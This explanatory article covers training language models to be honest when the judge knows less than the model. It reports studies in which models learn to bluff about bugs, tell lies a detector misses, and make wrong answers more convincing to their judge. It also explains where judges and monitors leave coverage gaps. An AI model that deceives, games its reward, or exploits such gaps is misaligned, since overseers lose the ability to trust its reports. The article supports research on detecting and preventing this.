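# Training a model to be honest with a judge that knows less than it does

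## The training set-up and the three ways a judge can fall short

Honesty training is the part of a language model's training that aims to stop the model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from making false or deceptive claims. One method uses a judge, which is a person or, more often, a second language model. The judge reads the first model's answers and deducts points for claims it considers false or deceptive, and training changes the model's behaviour based on these deductions. Each deduction is called an honesty penalty. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward) for whatever chooses the actions.

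Such a penalty misses lies that the judge doesn't notice and punishes true statements that the judge mistakes for false ones. Both errors become serious when the judge knows less, sees less or reasons worse than the policy.

### From a verdict to a reward

The policy receives a question and samples several answers, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The judge scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine which words it picks, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithm uses only the scores, without any explanation of them. Training repeats these steps many times, and the policy drifts towards whatever earns high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, therefore treats the reward as a proxy for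 what the developers want.

With an honesty penalty, the reward has two parts:

reward = task score − λ × dishonesty verdict

The task score measures how well the answer accomplishes the task. The verdict is zero when the judge finds the answer honest and a positive number when it does not, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developers choose. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this form for agents, meaning models that act through tools such as search engines. One model reads the full record of what the agent did and writes an accusation, and a fixed verifier checks the accusation against the record. The system then subtracts λ times the verifier's score from the agent's reward.

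λ must be large enough that lying scores lower than honesty. Suppose a policy has failed to finish a job, and admitting the failure earns 0.4 while falsely reporting success earns 1.0. If the judge catches the lie every time, a λ of 0.5 still leaves the lie with 0.5, which is more than honesty earns, while a λ of 0.8 leaves it with only 0.2. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect verifier and provided that some honest policy also does the task best, the agent does best by being honest once the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deception. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are too small to make a bad accusation outscore a good one and the penalty stays large enough. But λ multiplies the verdict, which is zero when the judge misses a lie, so a missed lie gets no penalty however large λ is.

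Developers get their scores from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and the policy trains against the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the judgments instead. According to a textbook chapter published by Manning, AI labels cost a fraction as much as human labels, and human labels are noisier but less biased.

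*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of two algorithms that recur in the experiments. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same reward, high or low, the policy learns nothing from that question.

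Direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses pairs of answers to train the policy to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows, one can calculate an answer's reward from how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the starting model. The judge influences training by choosing which answer is preferred.

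### Honesty and correctness

An honest speaker says what they believe, which may differ from what is true. A friend who sincerely sends you to the wrong platform is honest but mistaken. A friend who wants you to miss the train, but misreads the timetable and so names the right platform, has lied even though what they said is true.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model lies when it makes a statement that contradicts its belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it the same thing three times in neutral terms (with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no) and credit it with a belief only if the answers agree. They then raise the same matter in a prompt that gives the model a reason to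 lie, and compare its response with that belief.

None of the 30 models tested on 1,500 such cases was openly honest in more than 46% of them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These figures are for models from early 2025, but they are a good reason not to read a high score on a factual test as a sign of honesty.

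A judge used in training usually has none of these tools. It reads one answer and cannot see what the policy takes to be true. Researchers can sometimes find this out by examining the model's internal workings. Where they cannot, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined".

An experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) suggests that a model's answer can differ from its internal state. The model earned reward for declaring a program correct, which the automatic checker could not verify, and for supplying an input that exposed a bug, which it could verify. In some runs the model learned to bluff. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, still recovered the truth in those runs, even though the researchers had fitted it before training began.

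Adding the neutral questions to the training loop might not fix the problem, since the policy could learn to give the same false answer to those too. So the judge grades correctness when it has some way to establish the truth, and otherwise grades plausibility. In practice, the honesty penalty then falls on sincere mistakes as well as lies, and misses lies that sound right. Most experiments in the field measure wrong answers, because an answer key can identify those, so their results are only indirect evidence about lying.

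### What the judge lacks

The simplest way a judge can fall short is by lacking a fact it needs. A reference-free judge sees the question and the answer but no answer key, like someone marking a pub quiz without the answer sheet. That person can mark the question about the capital of Peru, but has to guess at the one about who won the country's 1985 election.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, argue that such a judge can only grade by solving the problem again. In their model, the judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, and passes the policy's answer if the two match. If there are *k* possible answers and the judge's errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, it passes a right answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counting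 half, comes to

½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1)).

At *c* = 1/*k*, the success rate of blind guessing, the formula gives one half, and the judge's marks carry no information. Chen and colleagues regard the formula as an upper limit, because a judge and a policy with similar training tend to find the same wrong answers convincing. On five-option questions in research mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet solved 27%, little better than guessing. The limit was 0.54 and the measured value was 0.49. On factual questions, where Sonnet solved 57%, the limit was 0.78 and the measured value was 0.74. The measured value exceeded the limit in one of the five comparisons, on graduate science questions where the researchers could not separate the judge's skill from the effect of question difficulty.

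An answer key does not always solve the problem. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers swapped the reference answers for different ones, and the judges often failed to grade by the key when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Access to a search engine does not always solve it either, at least for people. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let volunteers check long GPT-4 answers online. The volunteers became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

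A judge may know plenty and still not have seen the evidence. A motorist whose garage bill lists new brake pads may understand brakes perfectly well but has only the bill to go on. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in agents, where the evaluator sees the outcome but not the actions that led to it. They build on an earlier theorem: if a policy that does worse work than the best policy earns the highest observed reward, the evaluator must be overrating it, relative to the best policy, by at least the difference in the quality of their work. The obvious remedy is to give the evaluator the record of the agent's actions, so their monitor reads every step.

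That remedy does not help a judge that cannot follow the reasoning. A parent can read every line of a teenager's calculus homework with the textbook open and still miss the bad step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this failure with 200 solutions that leading models had written to 80 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Experts marked each of the 1,860 steps right or wrong, and 29 models then tried to do the same. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 on right steps and its accuracy on wrong steps averaged 87%, where random guessing would average 50%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 54%, and the reported figures imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones.

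The other weak models also marked nearly everything correct. In one case, a solution asserted an identity for all values but proved it for only one, and a mid-sized judge did not flag the step. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that models are similarly lenient outside mathematics when they have no reference, because most answers look strong in isolation.

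### Why checking can be easier than solving

A weaker judge can still be useful because grading an answer often doesn't require solving the problem. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes a minute with a pencil.

A recent example comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Alpöge released it as a formalization, reportedly of about 17 million lines, in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step mechanically. That program could never have found the proof. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the claim in words, and mathematicians disputed this point over an OpenAI proof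 about fluid flow two months earlier. Liu also notes a milder form of the advantage in ordinary prose, where language models that fail to locate an error can often correct it once someone tells them where it is.

Pandit and colleagues found that three leading models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' skill as judges, because a judge that marked every step correct would be right as often as the solver. Only the margin above that level reflects an ability to detect errors. Their other results suggest that a model needs some ability to solve such problems in order to check them.

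The advantage depends on having something to check against, and Chen and colleagues limit their own model for this reason. A rubric, outside evidence, or a quick local test, such as whether the units match, can make grading easier than solving. Without these, the judge has to work out the answer itself.

Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points to questions with many right answers, where a solver needs only one easy example but a checker must judge borderline cases. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be hard to decide whether two large networks with the same number of links share a structure. A claim that a program has a bug can also be easier to check than a claim that it has none, because one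 input that crashes the program proves the first claim, while no single input proves the second.

### Why the judge is so often the weaker party

A developer's newest model is usually its strongest, so the model that grades it tends to be older, smaller or cheaper. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. They consider human grading impractical when a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). They used a judge's verdict directly as the reward in their work on debate, in which a second model argues against an answer before the judge decides.

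Expert time is also scarce. The 200 solutions in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours to annotate, or over two and a half hours each on average, and a training run produces far more than 200 answers. Liu calls verification "the expensive step" in mathematics, now that models generate papers faster than referees can read them.

People once had the compensating advantage of knowing things the models did not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment on human oversight and concluded that this extra knowledge probably explained part of its success. They expect the advantage to shrink as models improve.

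### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can make a false acceptance, where it passes a wrong or dishonest answer, or a false rejection, where it fails a true or honest one. Many papers call a false acceptance a false positive. The percentages in the table come from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compared a language-model judge with human graders on questions about Korean statutes. The human verdicts serve as the ground truth, meaning the correct answer independent of the judge.

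| | Judge passes the answer | Judge fails the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Correct acceptance: 61.2% | False rejection: 10.8% |
| Answer is wrong | False acceptance: 0.9% | Correct rejection: 27.1% |

This judge could see the official answer, and it was strict. It failed 15% of the right answers and passed about 3% of the wrong ones. Many of the false rejections happened because the official answer was brief and the judge marked down responses that gave more detail. The false acceptances were often generic answers that lacked a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

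In honesty training, the policy gets its full task score for a falsehood if the judge mistakenly accepts it, and loses the penalty from its score if the judge mistakenly rejects a true statement. Chen and colleagues let judges decide which changes to a model's written instructions to keep, and the balance between the two mistakes varied across judges. A judge that could tell right answers from wrong ones admitted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the good ones. Judges that could not tell them apart admitted a third of the harmful changes on factual questions and half on mathematics. These figures are rough because each condition had only two or three runs.

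Developers can reduce one kind of mistake by making a judge stricter or more lenient, but this increases the other kind, and with a weak judge the increase can be large. Liu reports a test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a deliberately modest choice, had to judge mathematical proofs while failing no more than 5% of the valid ones. It caught 54% of the invalid proofs in Hard2Verify. On two other collections it caught none, because it could stay under the limit only by passing every proof.

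## Why a penalty that misses some lies can still reward lying

When the judge accepts lies or rejects true answers, it changes how much reward the model gets for lying compared with telling the truth. Lying can therefore get more reward than honesty even when the judge catches most lies.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a lie raises the task score by *g*, say because it reports a success that never happened. The judge flags a lie with probability *d* and a truthful answer with probability *f*, and each flag costs λ points. On average the lie gains *g* and loses λ*d*, while the truthful answer loses λ*f*. Honesty earns more only if

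λ(*d* − *f*) > *g*.

Deterrence also depends on *f*, the rate at which the judge flags true statements. A judge that flags 90% of lies deters nothing if it also flags 90% of true statements, because switching to honesty doesn't reduce the expected penalty. A judge that flags only 40% of lies, but never flags a true statement, deters every lie worth less than 0.4λ. The policy doesn't have to calculate this, because training favours whichever kind of answer scores higher.

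Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case where the judge's verdict is the whole reward, so *g* is zero. They rate a judge by how often it passes right answers minus how often it passes wrong ones, which in the notation above is (1 − *f*) − (1 − *d*), or *d* − *f*. In their mathematical model of GRPO, wrong answers die out when this number is positive, hold steady when it is zero and take over when it is negative. They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while flipping some of the rewards at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when the number was positive and fell when it was negative.

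In their model, a judge that is only slightly better than chance brings the policy to the same final accuracy as a perfect judge, but takes longer. This depends on *g* being zero. In that case, a judge that cannot tell lies from truths leaves the policy unchanged, but once lying raises the task score, the policy drifts towards lying under such a judge.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such one-step arithmetic predicts the end of a whole training run. They used programming and arithmetic tasks where one check accepted some wrong answers, and a reliable check that took more resources could examine only a share of them. They calculated from the starting model whether training would push the wrongly accepted answers up or down. This correctly predicted whether training would suppress those answers in 33 of 39 runs. They also found that giving a caught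 answer the same score as an ordinary failure only removed the push towards it. Training pushed such answers down only when a caught answer scored below an ordinary failure.

### The coverage gap

The condition has to hold for each kind of question separately, because a policy can be honest about one subject and lie about another. In an invented example, a lie gains *g* = 0.3 and the penalty weight λ is 1, so honesty earns more reward than lying wherever *d* − *f* is above 0.3.

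| | 80% of topics | 20% of topics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lies the judge flags (*d*) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Share of truths the judge flags (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| λ(*d* − *f*) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Does honesty pay? | Yes | No | It seems to |

On most topics, a lie gains 0.3 and loses 0.9, for a net loss of 0.6. On the remaining fifth, the judge flags lies and truths equally often, so both lose 0.15 and the lie still scores 0.3 more than the truth. Increasing λ doesn't help there, because both losses grow by the same amount. These topics are a coverage gap, meaning a set of claims on which the judge can't distinguish true from false, so the penalty gives the model no reason to be honest.

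A developer who tested the judge before training would have found that it caught 75% of lies, more than twice the rate needed to make honesty score better than lying on average. But training removes the lies that lose points and keeps the ones that gain them, so the surviving lies are all on the topics where the judge catches 15%.

The judge's records would not show the problem either. After training, the judge flags 5% of answers on the easy topics and 15% on the hard ones, or 7% overall, which is the same overall rate it would flag for a perfectly honest policy.

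A judge with a little skill in the gap is not much better. If it flags 17% of lies and 15% of truths, *d* exceeds *f* by 0.02, and λ must exceed 15 before honest answers score higher than lies. At that weight, the penalty takes more than 2 points off a truthful answer on average. If a good answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns nothing, the model does best on these topics by refusing to answer.

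Experiments support the idea that a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well training will go. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a perfect checker to which they added errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but consistent false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer within a fixed margin of the right number, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. The researchers then halved the range, accepting near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse.

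A very high rate of false rejection did less harm in the same experiments. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first almost all correct answers were in English. Training started slowly but recovered, and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but false acceptances that the policy can learn to produce on demand can stop or reverse it, sometimes even when they are rare at first. They also point out that nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of answers, whereas in training the answers change as the policy does. In one study they cite, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but 17% from a strong one.

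### Why the training record does not reveal the gap

A developer can't find the gap by studying the training logs alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check supplies the reward. The proof compares two situations with the same starting model, questions and judge. Every answer the judge accepts is right in the first situation, but some are wrong in the second. Training depends only on the judge's verdicts, which are the same in both situations, so the answers, rewards and parameter updates follow the same pattern. No monitor that uses only these records can therefore tell the two situations apart.

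Knowing that errors exist doesn't help much, because the records don't show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers. The problem can reinforce itself, because errors contribute more to each update as their share of accepted answers grows.

The proofs assume a judge that never changes and never rejects a correct answer, and they concern guarantees that must hold whatever the truth is. A monitor that knows something about the subject brings in outside information, which the proofs exclude. Moya and colleagues also propose bringing in outside information as a remedy, by auditing some of the accepted answers to establish whether they are correct. In their experiment with a language model, the judge's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based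 on audits reversed the trend.

### When only one of two verdicts can be checked

Some coverage gaps come from the task, so even a very capable judge would have them. In the bluffing experiment in *Honesty Is a Race*, for example, a model declares a Python function buggy or correct. A checker can confirm "buggy" from a counterexample (an input that makes the function go wrong) but cannot confirm "correct". So the model receives a reward of *b* for "correct" without any check, *r* for "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and nothing for "buggy" with an invalid one.

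When the program does have a bug, "correct" is a bluff that pays *b* every time. An honest attempt pays *r* only if the counterexample works. If this happens with probability *p*, the attempt pays *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore survive when *pr* is larger than *b*, or

*pr*/*b* > 1.

GRPO applies this comparison within each group of sampled answers. If a group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, the bluffs score above the group's average when *b* exceeds *pr* and below it otherwise, apart from luck. In the deterrence condition, *d* is zero for this lie, so no penalty can deter it. The developers have to set *r* high enough that honest attempts score better than bluffs.

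One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen built for programming, found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time before training. With *b* = 0.3, the break-even value of *r* is 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41. An honest attempt earns 0.285 on average at *r* = 0.388, slightly less than the bluff, and 0.375 at *r* = 0.51. The table shows the results of 100 training steps at four values of *r*, with one run each.

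| Reward for a valid counterexample (*r*) | *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs the model calls buggy | Correct programs the model calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

The researchers tested the rule in seven conditions. Two used the code task, one with the Qwen model and one with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Four used logic puzzles, where another 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to decide whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. A proof can show that it follows, and a complete list of everything derivable can show that it does not. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of *b* for an unproved "it follows", so that this verdict had the same role as "correct" in the code task. The last condition used school mathematics, with "I don't know"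 as the safe answer.

The researchers count a run as collapsed if the model gives the honest verdict on at most 20% of the questions that call for it. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed in any of the seven conditions. In six conditions, they found both a ratio at which training collapsed and one at which honesty survived. The range between these ratios contained 1 in four conditions and lay slightly below 1 in the other two. This is a good result for a rule whose only measured input is the model's success rate before training.

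#### The race and the lottery

Honesty can survive in runs that start slightly below the threshold because *p* changes during training. The checker rewards only counterexamples or lists that work, so the model gets better at producing them. If *p* rises quickly enough, honest attempts start to earn more reward than bluffs before the model stops making them.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict *r* with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The expected reward at the start was the same, but getting better at supplying valid evidence no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

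The clearest case is the easier logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95. All four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 over the same period, which raised the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs ended at 1% honest or less.

#### The early dip and the ceiling

In the table, the run at a ratio of 1.25 ended with the model identifying only 39% of the buggy programs, although the rule favours honesty there. It had fallen to 0% by step 30 and was still climbing back when training stopped. The cause is the correct programs in the training set. On these, "correct" is the right answer, and early in training an update that makes the model answer "correct" on one program makes it do so on nearly all of them, including the buggy ones. The full condition for honesty to rise at a given step is

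*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ,

where *p̃* is the success rate on the programs about which the model still wavers, and κ (kappa) is the strength of the pull from the correct programs. κ starts large and shrinks as the model settles its answers on those programs. In the code task, honesty rose from the start only if *pr*/*b* was above about 2.1. Between 1 and 2.1 it fell first and recovered later.

When the researchers trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs at the same ratio of 1.25, the dip disappeared. By step 10 it identified 92% of the buggy programs, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But with no correct programs in its training, it was calling every correct program buggy by step 30.

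The spillover also works in the other direction, which limits how large the reward for the honest verdict can usefully be. Above a ratio of about 2.2 in the code task, the push to answer "buggy" outweighs the push from correct programs to answer "correct". At a ratio of 3, the Qwen model recognized only 45% of correct programs as correct, and Phi only 52%. Honesty rises from the start only above a ratio of 2.1, so almost no ratio gives steady progress without this side effect. The logic puzzles allowed a wider range, with an estimated upper limit near 4 for the easier version.

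#### Starting generous, then cutting

Because *p* rises and κ falls during training, a ratio that would ruin a model early on can be safe later. The researchers therefore started with a large reward for certified answers and reduced it once the trained model's success rate put the new ratio above 1.

On the easier logic puzzles, the model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which was then cut to 0.95, calculated with the original *p*. Because the model's success rate had improved, the true ratio was 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. On the harder puzzles, where only certified answers were rewarded during the initial high-reward phase, three later runs at a reduced reward never fell below 67% honest. Three runs that started at that reduced reward fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and had recovered only to between 20% and 47% after 160 steps.

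#### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that answers "it follows" on every puzzle might have lost the ability to tell which goals follow, in which case its wrong answers would be mistakes rather than bluffs. The researchers checked this on the easier logic puzzles with the linear probe from the previous section, which reads the model's activations (its internal numerical state). In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a puzzle whose goal follows above one whose goal doesn't in 92% to 99% of pairs.

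However, the probe would have been poor at flagging the model's false answers. Its scores for the puzzles without a solution had drifted upwards, so with the cutoff chosen before training it misclassified 55% to 98% of them, matching the model's false answer. The scores still distinguished puzzles with a solution from those without one, but the old cutoff no longer separated the two groups correctly.

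These results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained for 30 to 200 steps. Each code result comes from a single run, and the probe evidence covers only the logic task. The gap in the logic task exists only because the researchers chose to create it. When they rewarded only certified answers, the models stayed at least 90% honest. That option isn't available for code, because if "correct" earned no reward, "buggy" would be the only answer that did.

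### When the judge reads the policy's activations

If a model's activations still distinguish true from false, a judge that reads them might catch lies it would miss from the text alone. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used such a detector during training.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has a background, a question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. An answer counts as deceptive if the background directly contradicts it. In one example, the background says that an app recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks if anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has. This is closer to lying than what most experiments in the field study. The model is given the right answer, so a false one is unlikely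 to be a sincere mistake.

The researchers used 5% of the examples to train the detector, a simple classifier on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They then simulated a cheap labeller, who prefers deceptive answers unless the detector raises an alarm, and a careful labeller, who reviews every alarm. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These values determined the preferred answer in each pair. The researchers trained the policy on these preferences with either GRPO or DPO, and for GRPO they first trained a reward model on the preferences. The detector played no further part in training.

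The careful labeller clears truthful answers that the detector flags, so *f* is zero. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* points on average. A truthful answer earns 1 point, so lying earns more only when *d* is below one third. By this arithmetic, a detector that catches half of all lies should be enough to make truthful answers score higher on average.

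With GRPO, the trained policies lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the dataset. At 70%, a lie should earn −0.1 points on average, against 1 for the truth. But other models had written the lies in the dataset, and the policies' own lies got past the detector nearly every time, so the effective *d* was close to zero. Unlike in the worked example above, where the gap is a fixed set of topics, the policy's answers moved towards the gap during training.

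Three conditions made the outcome more honest.

The first was a better detector. With one that caught 95% of lies, a GRPO policy lied in 8% of its answers. Catching more lies also meant more false alarms, and catching over 99% of them meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. These false alarms add work when the careful labeller reviews every alarm. The researchers also tried omitting the review, so that false alarms lowered the scores of truthful answers. This avoided most of the labelling and gave similar results at moderate detection rates, but lying increased again in some runs when the detector caught more than 90% of lies and false alarms became common. These results are preliminary.

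Stronger regularization also reduced lying. Regularization subtracts more from the policy's reward the further its outputs move from those of a reference model, which in this case rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strong regularization brought lying close to zero, while weak regularization produced policies that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a detector that caught about 91%, the strength of regularization mattered much less.

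The training algorithm also mattered. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and in 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies. A DPO policy never tries its own answers during training, so it has little chance to learn which lies the detector misses.

Regularization and DPO worked by limiting how far the policy could move, but they didn't change the rewards, so an undetected lie still received twice the reward of the truth. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, but they doubt that regularization this strong is practical for the largest models. Their experiments used one dataset and simulated labellers. GRPO with a more precise reward model needed a better detector to keep the policy honest, which suggests that the problem could grow as training methods improve.

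*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a later study of the same set-up, found that the detector is much worse at catching spontaneous lies than lies the prompt called for. The study measured how often the detector scores a deceptive answer above a truthful one, where guessing gives 0.5. For all lies together, the result was 0.94 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 with a 70-billion-parameter one. For lies the prompt called for, it was 0.90 or higher. For spontaneous lies, which honesty training most needs to catch, it was between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the data used to train the detector.

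### How accurate the judge has to be

The monitoring system of Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, tolerates small errors by its verifier, and a theorem they published in November 2026 limits how large those errors can be. A perfect verifier scores a monitor's report +*c* if it correctly exposes a deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −*c* otherwise. The error ε (epsilon) is the largest difference, over all possible cases, between a real verifier's average score for a report and the perfect score. Honesty remains the agent's best strategy if ε is less than *c*/2 and the penalty, after an allowance for the error, still exceeds the gain from deceiving.

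With a perfect verifier, the right report scores at least *c* higher than any wrong one. Verifier errors can lower the right report's score by ε and raise a wrong one's by ε, which narrows the gap by 2ε. As long as ε is less than half of *c*, the monitor still does best by reporting truthfully, and the agent has to expect a truthful monitor.

Because ε is the verifier's worst-case error, a single coverage gap is enough to break the guarantee, however well the verifier does elsewhere. If the verifier gives the same average score to a sound accusation and a fabricated one, its error on one of them is at least *c*, twice the limit.

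Li and colleagues also compared six versions of their verifier on a question-answering task where the agent could cheat by using a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. The agent used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases with the four versions whose estimated error was below the limit, and almost every time with the two above it. But each estimate is twice the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, while the theorem requires the worst case. A verifier could therefore meet the limit on this measure and still have a coverage gap.

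## What a judge scores when it cannot check the answer

A language model judging a finished answer without a reference often rates how plausible the answer looks. Chen and colleagues assumed in their formula that the judge instead works out its own answer and compares it with the policy's. A policy trained on plausibility ratings is rewarded for looking right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how large the gap between looking right and being right can become.

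### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou used self-play, where one model both writes the answers and judges them. The main runs used the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model, now acting as the judge, scored each answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of 0.5 or higher counted as a pass.
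3. For each question, the system paired an answer that passed with one that failed.
4. DPO trained the model to favour the answer that passed.

Zhou ran two rounds of self-play with each of three random seeds. DPO looked fairly safe in Cundy and Gleave's experiments because their policy never trained on its own answers. In self-play, the policy does train on its own answers, and the second round's answers come from a model that the first round has already changed.

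Zhou also kept an answer key that was neither shown to the judge nor used in training. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 before training to 0.94 after, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.202. Accuracy was this low because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning when it wrote answers. With reasoning on, the same model solves 93% of these problems.

To find out what had changed, Zhou had the judge, as it was before training, grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 test questions, it passed 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, although the policy made about as many mistakes as before. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average, and tidy apart from the faulty arithmetic, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length. When Zhou instead rewarded the policy for matching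 the answer key, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The judge's reward therefore drove the inflation. Other researchers have reported this pattern with human evaluators.

An honesty penalty based on this judge would have become weaker during training. If every wrong answer counts as a falsehood, the judge at first flagged 35% of falsehoods (*d* in the deterrence condition) and 4% of true answers (*f*). After self-play, it flagged 9% and still about 4%. With λ = 1, the penalty could at first deter any falsehood worth less than 0.31 points, but after self-play only those worth less than 0.06.

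### How far the pass rate can exceed the accuracy

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, α (alpha) the share of wrong answers the judge passes and β (beta) the share of right answers it fails. The judge passes *a*(1 − β) of all answers correctly and (1 − *a*)α of them by mistake, so

pass rate = *a*(1 − β) + (1 − *a*)α.

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

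pass rate − *a* = (1 − *a*)α − *a*β.

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers with an accuracy of 0.20, and the judge has a false acceptance rate of 0.92 and a false rejection rate of 0.03. Of the 200 right answers, the judge passes 194 and fails 6. Of the 800 wrong ones, it passes 736. The pass rate is 0.93, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy is 0.736 − 0.006 = 0.73, which is close to what Zhou measured at the end of self-play.

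By the same formula, the gap was already 0.51 before self-play, when the judge passed 65% of wrong answers. Training added about 0.23. So most of the gap existed because the judge was too lenient from the start, and self-play then removed most of its remaining rejections of wrong answers.

Since α can't exceed 1 and β can't be negative, the gap is never larger than 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. This bound is true by arithmetic, because no judge can pass more than 100% of the answers, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments can show how close a policy gets to the bound, which the table calculates from the accuracy before training.

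| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling (1 − accuracy) | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths, reasoning off | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B, maths, reasoning off | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths, reasoning on | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

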